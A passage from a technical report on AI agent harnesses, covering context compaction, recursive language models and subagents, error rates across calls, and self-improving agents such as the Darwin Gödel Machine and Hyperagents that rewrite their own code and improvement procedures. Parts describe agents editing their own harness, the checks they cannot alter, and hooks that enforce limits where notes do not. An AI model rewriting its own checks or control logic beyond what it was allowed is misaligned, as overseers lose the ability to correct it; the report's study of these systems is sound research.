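### Masking against summaries

Losing a side constraint is a safety problem, but it may hardly affect a benchmark score. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) measured whether an open-source coding agent still finished its tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. Tool results made up about 84% of an average turn in preliminary tests, so they are an obvious place to save space.

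The study compared three versions of the same harness. The first kept the full history, and the second masked every tool result older than ten turns. Once 31 turns had accumulated, the third summarized the oldest 21 and kept the latest ten in full. Each later summary incorporated the previous one.

| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: masking | Solved: summaries | Cost per task (same order) |
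|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12, $0.55, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51, $0.46, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29, $0.61, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41, $0.18, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56, $0.24, $0.25 |

In four of the five rows, the differences in solved tasks could be due to chance, while the cost usually falls by about half. In the last row, the agent solved significantly fewer tasks with either method than with the full history, and summaries lowered the solve rate by nine percentage points. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly lowers performance, which is too generous given that result.

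Summaries also tended to make the agent work longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average run took 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The summarizing calls accounted for up to 7% of the cost, partly because they could reuse little cached text.

Combining masking with summaries did best, though the test covered only 50 tasks. The harness masked old results from the start and wrote a summary only after a further 43 turns had built up. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. With the original settings of 21 and ten turns, however, combining the methods made the agent more expensive.

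The right settings also depended on the rest of the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues applied masking to another agent, OpenHands, keeping ten results made performance much worse, and they had to keep 58 to match summaries. They attribute this to failed attempts at a command, which the first harness deletes from the history and OpenHands retains. A setting that works well in one harness may therefore work badly in another, which is a reason to tune each harness automatically. Researchers have since used automated search to find compaction code.

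The study provides less evidence about continuing a task past the context window. Its agents took about 21 turns to accumulate 30,000 tokens, so even the maximum of 250 turns would use roughly 360,000, well within Gemini's million-token window. In most runs, the methods saved money on tasks that would have fitted anyway. The models are also more than a year old.

### Dropping text without rewriting it

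In a newer study, *CliffCompaction*, Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026) include tasks that do outgrow the window. They argue that the danger of a summary is that it is mostly right. An agent that sees a plausible account of a file assumes it knows the file and does not open it again. If the text is visibly missing, the agent goes back to the source.

Their method therefore never rephrases anything. It lets the context grow to a set threshold and then applies fixed rules:

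- The system instructions, the user's first message and the most recent turns stay unchanged.
- Tool results of more than 500 characters disappear, and shorter ones stay.
- Each older tool call shrinks to its name and main arguments, so the agent can repeat it.
- Older reasoning keeps only its first 300 characters.
- The shortened text from the previous compaction disappears entirely.

The last rule prevents summaries of summaries, but by design, information from before the previous compaction survives only if it influenced something the agent did or wrote afterwards. According to the paper's text, user directives are kept for two compaction windows, but its pseudocode has no step that retains user messages after the first. Either way, the billing rule from turn 12 would be gone after the second compaction unless the agent had repeated it.

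On ordinary coding tasks, CliffCompaction performs about as well as the alternatives. With the open model Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified and a context of only 16,000 tokens, a sliding window solved 72.8% of tasks, CliffCompaction 71.3% and summaries 70.3%. The sliding window cost 9% more than keeping the full history, and was the only method that cost more. This fits the calculation about caching and qualifies the savings that Lindenbauer and colleagues found, because how much an agent saves by masking a little at every turn depends heavily on the discount for cached input.

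CliffCompaction had a clearer advantage on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Nguyen and colleagues ran the open model GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with contexts that peaked at about 45,000 tokens on average. The model solved 76.7% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with Claude Code's own compaction. With Claude Code's default setting of 200,000 tokens, it solved 73.0%.

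The long tasks came from KernelBench, in which the agent rewrites programs for graphics processors to make them run faster. One attempt can exceed a million tokens. Without compaction, 98% of the runs with Kimi K2.7 ended early, half of them within about 99 steps, because they filled the model's 256,000-token window. The resulting programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the standard versions on average. With CliffCompaction at a 128,000-token threshold, the agent's programs ran 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400.

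This is good evidence that a harness can carry a single task past the window. The frozen model kept making progress long after the point at which the plain harness had to stop. Compaction by rule was not essential to that, though:

| Method, 400 steps with Kimi K2.7 | Average speedup | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 2.86× | $21.52 |
| Summaries | 3.47× | $8.10 |
| Masking, then summaries | 3.33× | $12.84 |
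| CliffCompaction | 3.58× | $8.32 |

Ordinary summaries came within about 3% of CliffCompaction and cost slightly less, so there is little sign here that summaries of summaries decay badly. But forgetting probably does little harm on KernelBench. The best program so far is in a file, the agent can measure its speed again at any time, and forgetting an idea from step 30 leads at most to a repeated experiment. The task is more like adding up a million numbers than finding the first repeated name in a list. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their method with an external store that the agent writes to, which would matter most for tasks like finding the repeated name.

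### Compaction in Claude Code and Codex

Commercial agents combine several of these methods. Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt Claude Code's scheme for their comparison. First, the harness clears old tool results but keeps the calls and the five latest results. If that doesn't free enough room, a model rewrites the older turns as a structured summary. With a 128,000-token context, the rebuilt version starts clearing only once 20,000 tokens of removable text have accumulated, which limits cache invalidation.

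Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also compacts by fixed rules. According to Wang and Akella's *Agent Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (2026), Codex and Claude Code both rely on preset thresholds and general-purpose summarizing prompts chosen by their developers. Claude Code also ends a session if the context refills right after compaction three times in a row.

The two companies also offer compaction as a service to developers who build their own agents. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes this option in the documentation for its testing software, Inspect. The provider compresses the conversation into its own format, so the developer doesn't have to write a summarizing prompt. When Inspect does the summarizing itself, it can first warn the model to save anything important to a memory tool, much as MemGPT's harness did.

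Claude Code and Codex can both read standing instructions from a file, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex. Because the file is on disk, outside the conversation, the harness can restore it word for word after any number of compactions. A rule that must not be lost, such as leaving the billing module alone, is therefore much safer in this file than in a message at turn 12. The agent can also keep progress notes in ordinary project files and read them after a compaction.

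### Who decides when to compact

A fixed threshold triggers regardless of what the agent is doing. It may trigger just after a subtask ends, when the details no longer matter, or in the middle of a repair, when the agent still needs the files it has just read. The agent then has to reread those files, which fills the window again. Lindenbauer and colleagues list this insensitivity as a limitation of all the methods they tested.

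Users can adjust the threshold by hand. Raja (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Compact Across 15 Agents*, describes a team of agents where some coordinate projects all day and others do single coding jobs. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the coding agents compacted a median of 4.8 times an hour, so Raja raised their limit to 400,000 and left the coordinators at 200,000. In a one-week trial, Raja cleared the context between tasks instead of compacting it and found no proven savings. Clearing removes old text, but the agent then has to reload files, and the two effects can cancel out.

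The agent can judge which files it still needs better than a rule based on token counts can, so one approach lets the agent label the material and leaves the deletion to fixed code. *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a system in which the agent divides its work into episodes of different types and records which episodes depend on which. When the context exceeds its budget, the code removes episodes in order of priority, without using a language model. It spares the user's messages, so the billing rule would stay in the context. Nguyen and colleagues object that such schemes need changes to each harness and make poor use of the cache.

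Another approach lets the model decide when to compact its context. The blog post *Context Compaction Is a Decision, Not a Threshold* summarizes research on one such method, SelfCompact. It matched or exceeded the quality of summaries at fixed intervals while using far fewer tokens, and the post reports savings of 30 to 70% on long tasks. The model compacts less often and at better moments, so it has less lost material to reconstruct. One remaining risk is that a model that works badly in a crowded context may also be bad at recognizing that the context is crowded.

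The agent can also write the policy itself. Wang and Akella, at the University of Texas at Austin, built a harness called ext in which agents write policies for their own execution, including compaction. They based the design on eBPF, a part of Linux that lets users run small programs inside the operating system's core after a verifier has checked that they are safe. In ext, a verifier must prove that each policy satisfies specified rules before the harness loads it. Developers keep control of what a policy may do, while the agent can adapt it to the task. This is a limited form of self-modification, because the agent can rewrite part of its harness as it works but not the part that checks the changes. The proof covers only the specified rules, so a policy can pass and still discard text the agent will need if no rule forbids it.

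Wang and Akella compared ext's compaction with unmodified Claude Code by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 build a server for a social network like Mastodon within a context budget of 100,000 tokens. They conclude that the timing of compaction determines whether the build finishes. This is plausible because, under Claude Code's rule for ending sessions, an agent that has to reload too much after each compaction can fill its context three times in a row and lose the session. But they ran each setup only once, and two runs of the same agent on a job this large can differ a great deal by chance.

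## Recursive calls and subagents: splitting work over fresh contexts

Compaction and masking clear a context after it has filled up. A harness can also keep most material out of the context by using recursive calls to hand pieces of the work to fresh contexts. If the model instance that receives a piece is a full agent with its own tools and loop, developers call it a subagent. Yang and colleagues proved that recursive calls to a fixed depth add no computational power over summaries, so the benefit of such calls must be in accuracy or cost.

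### How a Recursive Language Model works

The best-known design is the Recursive Language Model (RLM), which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025. Despite its name, it is a harness that works with a frozen model. The main model, called the root, never receives the whole input.

1. The harness starts a Python session and stores the input there as a variable. It also provides a function that sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply.
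2. The root reads the question and a short description of the input, such as its length and how to access it.
3. The root writes code to inspect the input, for instance by printing the first lines or searching for a word. The harness runs the code and shows the root a shortened version of whatever it prints.
4. The root writes code that cuts the input into pieces and calls a model on each, often in a loop. The replies go into variables rather than into the root's window.
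5. More code combines the replies. The root then names the variable that holds the answer, and the harness returns its contents.

A loop of a few lines can start thousands of calls, and the answer can be longer than any model's window. The root's own window still limits how many turns it can take. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a window of 272,000 tokens has room for about 136 turns.

In one run, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The answer was somewhere in 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 wrote code that searched for likely words, including the names of stews it knew. It then called a model on a document with a promising match and got a name, which two further calls confirmed. The run cost eight cents because hardly any of the text passed through a model, and it depended on a good guess at the keywords.

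### Scores and costs with 2025 models

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the pieces. They varied the input from 2^13 to 2^20 tokens. The RLM consistently outperformed plain GPT-5 on inputs longer than 2^14 (16,384) tokens, and it kept working beyond GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens.

The main comparison included inputs of up to 11 million tokens, about forty times the context window. OpenCode, in the third row, is an open-source coding agent.

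| Method with GPT-5 | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
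| RLM, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Cost per task, one level | $0.11 | $0.99 | $0.43 | $0.33 |

On the code and research questions, most of the gain comes from keeping the input outside the context window. With the input in a file, OpenCode did slightly better than the one-level RLM, and the RLM without recursive calls came close. Recursive calls helped more on the two OOLONG tasks, where a model has to judge the meaning of nearly every line. One level of calls added 20 points on OOLONG and 14 on OOLONG-Pairs.

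The RLM cost $0.99 per question, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 it would have cost to read every research document with GPT-5-mini. On OOLONG, however, the RLM cost three times as much as plain GPT-5. A few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average, and the standard deviation was $0.85.

### Inputs that already fit

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) tested the same design on a wider range of tasks. On inputs below 131,000 tokens, the RLM often scored lower than the plain model. Even on long inputs, GPT-5 did better without recursive calls on two of three benchmarks. It scored 65.2% without them and 59.5% with them on questions about code, and 89.7% and 86.0% on research questions. The calls helped only on OOLONG, by 2.5 points. Recursion suited code and structured data better than dialogues and documents, where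 the answer often depends on understanding the whole text.

This conflicts with the finding that the RLM pulls ahead at about 16,000 tokens. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference, since that finding rests only on a search task and the two OOLONG tasks. But both groups used OOLONG, and their disagreement on it remains unexplained. Each group had only about 50 OOLONG tasks per length, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance.

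The 131,000-token figure is where Alizadeh and colleagues divided their results into short and long inputs, not a measured length at which splitting starts to help. That length has probably risen, because models of late 2026 handle long inputs much better than GPT-5 did.

### Searching, counting, pairing and noticing

Dividing the work does not help when a single passage holds the answer and the text fits into the window. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested two open models on 20 such searches each. DeepSeek v3.2 found all 20 items on its own, 17 with one level of recursive calls and 14 with two. Kimi K2 found all 20 on its own and 18 at either depth. DeepSeek's average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3 with one level and 344.5 with two. In one failed run, the question asked for "special magic numbers" in the text, and DeepSeek answered with the magic numbers of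 nuclear physics. These results come from single runs.

Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6% to 60.0% with one level of recursive calls and 55.0% with two. Yet the task should suit recursion, because it requires a count over every line and each line can be judged separately. Some failures were formatting errors in which the model returned Python code for printing the answer instead of the answer itself, which a better harness could catch. DeepSeek's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but the 0% was also due to a formatting failure, so the rise doesn't show that it read the text any better.

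The root may also stop early. In a run that Zhang and colleagues describe, Qwen3-Coder was asked to compare how often two categories occurred among 3,182 questions and told not to estimate. The code it finally ran labelled only the first 1,000. That sample was large enough to show which category was more common, so the answer was correct, but it would almost certainly have been wrong if the task had asked for an exact count.

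A typical OOLONG-Pairs query asks for all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question of certain kinds. The model only has to label each question once, and ordinary code can then form the pairs. In one run, the code produced a list of 10,731 pairs, which no model had to write out. The work would be far greater if every pair needed its own judgement. For example, checking 1,000 contracts for contradictions between any two would take 499,500 calls, or about $500 at a tenth of a cent each, unless the root could rule out most pairs in advance.

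The hardest case is information that the parent cannot predict it will need. Suppose an agent working on the web shop's slow checkout asks a subagent to look for slow queries in the shipping module. The subagent finds none, but it reads in a comment that shipping locks the cart table during price updates, which is the cause of the delay. It correctly reports "no slow queries", and its context disappears. The parent has no reason to ask about locks. A summary can lose the same fact, but an agent that summarizes its own work at least has the overall goal in its context when it chooses what to keep.

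None of these experiments isolates that case, but the weaker results on dialogues and documents are consistent with it. So is a result in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), in which RLMs of equal rank coordinate through shared state instead of reporting to one root. In two comparisons, this raised scores from 56.0% to 64.0% and from 55.8% to 60.3%, at slightly lower cost. A subagent can mention the lock in shared notes, but every agent that reads them uses some of its own window.

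### Subagents in coding products

Coding agents have usually started subagents through individual tool calls. The main agent writes an instruction, the harness runs the subagent, and the subagent returns a report. Every instruction and report takes up space in the main agent's context window. If each instruction and its report together took 200 tokens, processing a document with 1,772 entries at one call per entry would use about 354,000 tokens. Providers also limit how many tool calls a model can make in one turn.

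A script removes both limits, as the RLM's loop does. Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) report in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* that Anthropic has put this approach into a product as dynamic workflows, in which a coding agent writes a script that starts and coordinates subagents. They built a similar harness in which every worker is a full agent with files, a shell and web search. Workers can start their own workers, by default to a depth of three. Workers cannot see one another's contexts, and they write their results to a shared file that the parent reads at the end.

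With GPT-5, this harness scored 81.4% on 199 OOLONG tasks of up to 4 million tokens. Codex scored 71.8%, an RLM 64.4% and GPT-5 with the document in its prompt 59.2%. The three lower scores come from another group's experiments. Lumer and colleagues did not measure how many tokens their harness used, so some of the gain may come from more computation. Codex beat the RLM even though it relied mainly on pattern-matching code instead of having a model read each entry.

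*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the subagents of an RLM harness message one another directly. The harness raised the score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 95.5%. It also keeps memories, skills and prompts from one attempt to the next, so the result doesn't show how much the subagents contributed.

### Training for short contexts

Fresh contexts can help even when the full record would fit into the window, because they leave out material that could mislead the model. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small six-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One version read the full record of the calculation, and the other read only the current subproblem. Both were almost perfect on records of lengths seen in training. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit, the version that read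 only the subproblem got 99.3% right, and the other got 24.5%. Beyond five times the limit, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%.

The full record had let the model take shortcuts. In one experiment, the result of an inner call always matched the final answer during training. When the researchers broke that link, the model with the full record still copied the inner result in 92.7% of cases. The model with isolated contexts couldn't see the inner result and answered 87.3% correctly. The mathematical guarantee for isolation covers only subproblems that appeared in training, so isolation doesn't help with new kinds of subproblems.

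In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) found a similar pattern in a working harness. They trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Inside an RLM, its scores on the long tasks rose along with its training scores, while the plain model improved less. Pi, a coding agent with ordinary subagents, did well when code alone could solve the task but struggled when nearly every line needed a judgement. Some of its learned habits, such as writing out long lists by hand, worked only on short inputs. The researchers also trained a larger model, RLM-27B, which scored 26.9% higher on average than its starting model in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

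A frozen model cannot benefit from such training, but its harness can still split the work into calls that each resemble a short task the model already handles well.

### How errors add up across calls

Splitting a task creates more places for it to go wrong. If each of 64 calls is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99^64, or about 53%. At the same accuracy, making one call for each of 1,772 entries would produce about 18 errors on average. Each call would have to be right about 99.96% of the time for there to be a 50% chance that all 1,772 are right.

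How much an error matters depends on how the root combines the answers. Eighteen wrong labels rarely change which of two categories is more common, but they can easily make an exact count wrong. The harness built by Lumer and colleagues scored 69% on questions with a numerical answer and 87% to 89% on those asking for a label, a user or a comparison. In OOLONG-Pairs, wrongly including one user among 147 adds as many as 146 false pairs, about 1.4% of the list.

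Checks can recover much of the loss. The following figures again assume 64 calls at 99% accuracy.

| Check | Extra work | Chance that all 64 answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 53% |
| A test that catches nine errors in ten, then one retry | 64 tests and, on average, less than one retry | 93% |
| Majority of three calls, independent errors | 128 calls | 98% |
| Majority of three calls, half of the errors shared | 128 calls | 72% |

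The last row is probably the most realistic for repeated calls to one model, because an ambiguous entry can mislead the model every time. A test that works differently from the model, such as running the code, can catch errors that a vote would miss.

Alizadeh and colleagues ran the RLM eight times and took the most common answer. They also used the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning, but as they define the method, these can change the answer only in a tie. With GPT-5, the score rose from 59.5% to 68.9% on questions about code, from 86.0% to 92.4% on research questions and from 53.0% to 65.5% on OOLONG. Voting removed between about a quarter and a half of the errors. The runs were parallel, so the waiting time barely changed, but they used roughly eight times the computation.

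*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes another approach, which trains a recursive agent to judge its own subtasks. Using those judgements to choose among attempts at run time raised the agent's success rate further.

Checking the pieces doesn't help if the root divides the task badly or mishandles the results. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder stored a complete answer in a variable, recomputed it five times and then returned a different, wrong answer that it had written itself. Each level of recursion adds more roots that can make such mistakes. On OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 with one level of calls, 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline with depth largely to syntax errors in Qwen3-Coder's code. GPT-5 made fewer syntax errors, and its scores rose slightly with depth.

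Better instructions to the root can prevent some of these failures. In a later revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent steps. The model solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as an RLM, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. The researchers then added instructions to split each problem into self-contained steps, store every result, and verify it before any later step used it, for instance by asking again in different words. The overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the verification. People wrote these instructions, but they are ordinary text in the harness, so an agent that can edit its harness could write similar ones.

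## What counts as a harness that improves itself

People designed nearly all the methods described so far, from compaction rules to the instructions for a recursive root. A self-improving agent would have to find such methods itself. But developers use the term "self-improving" loosely. In its documentation, Nous Research applies it to *Hermes Agent*, a product that saves skills and knowledge between sessions, while researchers also apply it to agents that can rewrite all of their own code.

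### What changes, and who proposes the change

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the software around a model into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The possible changes can also be ordered by how much of the agent's behaviour they affect:

- Notes and instructions are text that the model reads, such as an AGENTS.md file.
- Skills and tools are saved procedures and programs that the agent can use again.
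- Memory code determines what the harness stores, retrieves and compacts.
- The whole harness also includes the loop, the checks and the rule for stopping.
- The improvement procedure produces the changes. It might be a prompt that tells a model to read failed runs and suggest a repair.

The proposer, which writes the change, can be the model that runs in the harness, a stronger model or a person. For an agent that maintains the web shop from the earlier examples, the combinations might look like this:

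| What changes | Proposed by the agent's own model | Proposed by a stronger model | Proposed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and instructions | It records that billing is off limits | It writes a checklist based on failed runs | The user writes the rule into AGENTS.md |
| Skills and tools | It saves its script for timing queries | It writes a code search tool | A developer installs a tool |
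| Memory code | It makes compaction keep all user messages | It tunes the compaction threshold | A developer writes fixed rules |
| Whole harness | It adds a test before the agent may stop | It rewrites the loop | A developer rebuilds the harness |
| Improvement procedure | It starts keeping a log of which edits helped | It rewrites the prompt for analysing failures | A researcher adapts the procedure to a new kind of task |

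Notes work only if the model follows them, whereas code takes effect regardless. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that the model treats both their instructions and its own notes as context, not as enforced configuration. To block an action whatever the model decides, the user has to install a hook, a small program that the harness runs before each tool call. For example, a hook can prevent unwanted edits to the billing files by rejecting them, while a note would only make them less likely.

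### A definition and some borderline cases

Ren and colleagues require a self-improvement to come from the agent's own activity and to last beyond the current task. This report also requires it to help, so a harness improves itself if a model proposes a change to it based on the agent's own runs, the change stays in place for later tasks, and the agent does better on those tasks as a result. The model's weights stay the same. If nobody has shown that later tasks go better, the agent has modified itself but may not have improved.

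Training a model's weights falls outside the definition because it changes the model. Ren and colleagues describe it as slower and more stable than changing the harness, which is easier to undo. Prompt tuning by developers changes the harness but also falls outside the definition, because a person decides what to change. The classification is less clear when a program proposes changes and a person picks the good ones. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to discard the bad ones.

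Retrying a task doesn't count either. An agent that fails a test, reads the error and tries again may well succeed, but it starts the next task with the same harness. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, instead studies agents that get each task only once and have to accumulate reusable experience as they go. Agents would face the same conditions in jobs where actions have lasting consequences and a second attempt may be impossible.

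Three cases show where the definition draws the line.

An agent that appends to its own instruction file is modifying itself at the lowest level, since the text comes from its own runs and lasts. Whether this improves the agent depends on the later tasks. A longer file takes up more of the context window each time it is loaded, and an outdated entry can mislead the model.

A tool that the agent writes for one task and then discards doesn't count. For example, the code that a Recursive Language Model writes to search a document is part of solving the task. If the agent saves the tool and uses it again, the harness has changed. An installer that runs only once also counts, as Ren and colleagues note, because its effect persists. By the same standard, the compaction policies that agents write in Wang and Akella's harness count only if later sessions keep them.

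When a stronger model improves a weaker model's harness using evidence from the weaker model's runs, the two models together form a self-improving system. But the stronger model diagnoses the faults and writes the repairs, and some of the gain may come from its writing its own knowledge into the harness. If the stronger model works in a separate harness, improving the weaker model's harness doesn't make it better at the next repair.

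### What current products let the agent change

Claude Code starts every session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, knowledge carries over through CLAUDE.md, which the user writes, and "auto memory", notes Claude writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. The harness loads both at the start of each conversation.

Claude Code and Codex both support skills, but neither automatically turns a useful discovery into one, according to CodeCut's hands-on test, *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills*. The user has to notice that a procedure is worth keeping, ask for a skill and review the result.

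Nous Research describes Hermes Agent as creating skills from experience and improving them as it uses them. This saves the user work, but CodeCut observes that skill collections get harder to maintain as they grow, because some skills become outdated and others overlap.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects messaging apps to a coding agent, allows more. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists text files that the harness loads every session, including AGENTS.md for operating instructions and SOUL.md for persona and boundaries. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* adds that USER.md holds what the agent learns about its user and that MEMORY.md holds long-term memory distilled from daily notes. OpenClaw's default instructions tell the agent to inspect and preserve existing settings before it changes configuration files or schedulers, which start programs at set times, so the agent can evidently change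 what runs on its machine. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, describes agents that install the tools they need and fix bugs.

An agent can save a note or skill without improving, so researchers have built systems that test each changed agent on a benchmark. Some of these systems let the agent edit any part of its code.

### From the Gödel machine to coding agents

The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward. Such proofs are infeasible for practical software. For example, nobody can prove that a search tool will help an agent, because that depends on how the model uses it.

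Later systems replace the proof with a test. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three predecessors to its system. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), revises a program that generates other programs, based on how good those programs are. Gödel Agent (2024) is a single system that both solves tasks and repeatedly modifies itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) does the same for programming, where solving tasks and editing itself take similar skills. Zhang and colleagues classify this agent as a hill climber, a method that keeps building on the best version so far and can get stuck when every small change makes that version worse.

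### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent. The agent has a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration produces one new agent.

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Under a simplified rule that divides the score by one plus the number of children, an agent with a score of 40% and three children would have a weight of 10, and an agent with 30% and no children would have a weight of 30. The weaker but less explored agent would be three times as likely to be chosen.
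2. The parent analyses logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one feature to add.
3. The parent receives that proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the child on 10 tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. On the bug-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the best candidates go on to a total of 200.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

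The last rule distinguishes the DGM from a hill climber, which keeps only improvements. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a hill climber would have discarded them.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used. The gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark, as expected when a system picks the best of many candidates on a few tasks. The SWE-bench gain was not checked in this way, since it was measured on tasks that helped select the best candidate.

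Many of the changes affect how fast the context window fills. The agents learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, and to replace a piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. Zhang and colleagues also list better management of long contexts as an improvement. Other changes made the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best result, so part of the gain may come from extra computation on each task.

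Two ablations, experiments that each remove one part of the system, suggest that the DGM benefits from letting improved agents write the edits and from keeping an archive of earlier agents. When the original agent wrote all the edits, scores rose early on and then levelled off. Without the archive, the system always built on the latest working version, so a bad edit made all later progress harder. The complete DGM scored higher than both versions on both benchmarks.

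The harnesses also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The newer model did no better than its predecessor in the original harness, so its extra ability was of little use without better tools. Transfer between benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

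The SWE-bench run counts as full self-improvement under the definition above, because the same model solved the tasks and wrote the edits. In the Polyglot run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks. Earlier edits could still affect later ones, because Claude worked inside the evolving harness.

The agents could not change how the system chose parents, maintained the archive or scored results. A fixed program also determined how an agent turned its logs into a proposal. The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and used models far behind current ones.

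### Agents that edit their own improver

The DGM relies on agents getting better at repairing themselves as they get better at repairing software. A skill such as writing poetry doesn't carry over in this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore made the improvement procedure editable too in *Hyperagents* (2026), which has the same first author as the DGM paper. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that can rewrite any part of the program, including itself. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) puts Gödel Agent in the same class, because its procedure for making changes is also editable.

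On Polyglot, this freedom brought no advantage. Over five runs, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the DGM's result. The differences appeared in two other kinds of task, where the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper or write a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during training. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

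| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by researchers to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The complete system did at least as well as the version that researchers had adapted by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. It clearly beat the version with a fixed meta agent, but the scores of zero exaggerate the contrast. The initial agent scored 0.0 on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model had no ability to judge them. Part of what the agents learned in the successful runs was to produce answers that the scoring program could read.

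In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the improver separately by giving hyperagents from these runs a new kind of task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent had 50 iterations to produce a better task agent and could not change itself. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agents and 0.630 with the transferred hyperagents. It was 0.620 when only the meta agent was transferred and 0.100 when only the task agent was. The gain therefore came mostly from the procedure for making improvements, rather than from what the task agent had learned about papers or robots.

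The procedure had improved largely because the meta agents kept records. They wrote a program to track scores across generations and built an external memory to carry conclusions and plans from one edit to the next. In one entry, they noted that generation 55 had the highest accuracy but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

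### Better evidence for each edit

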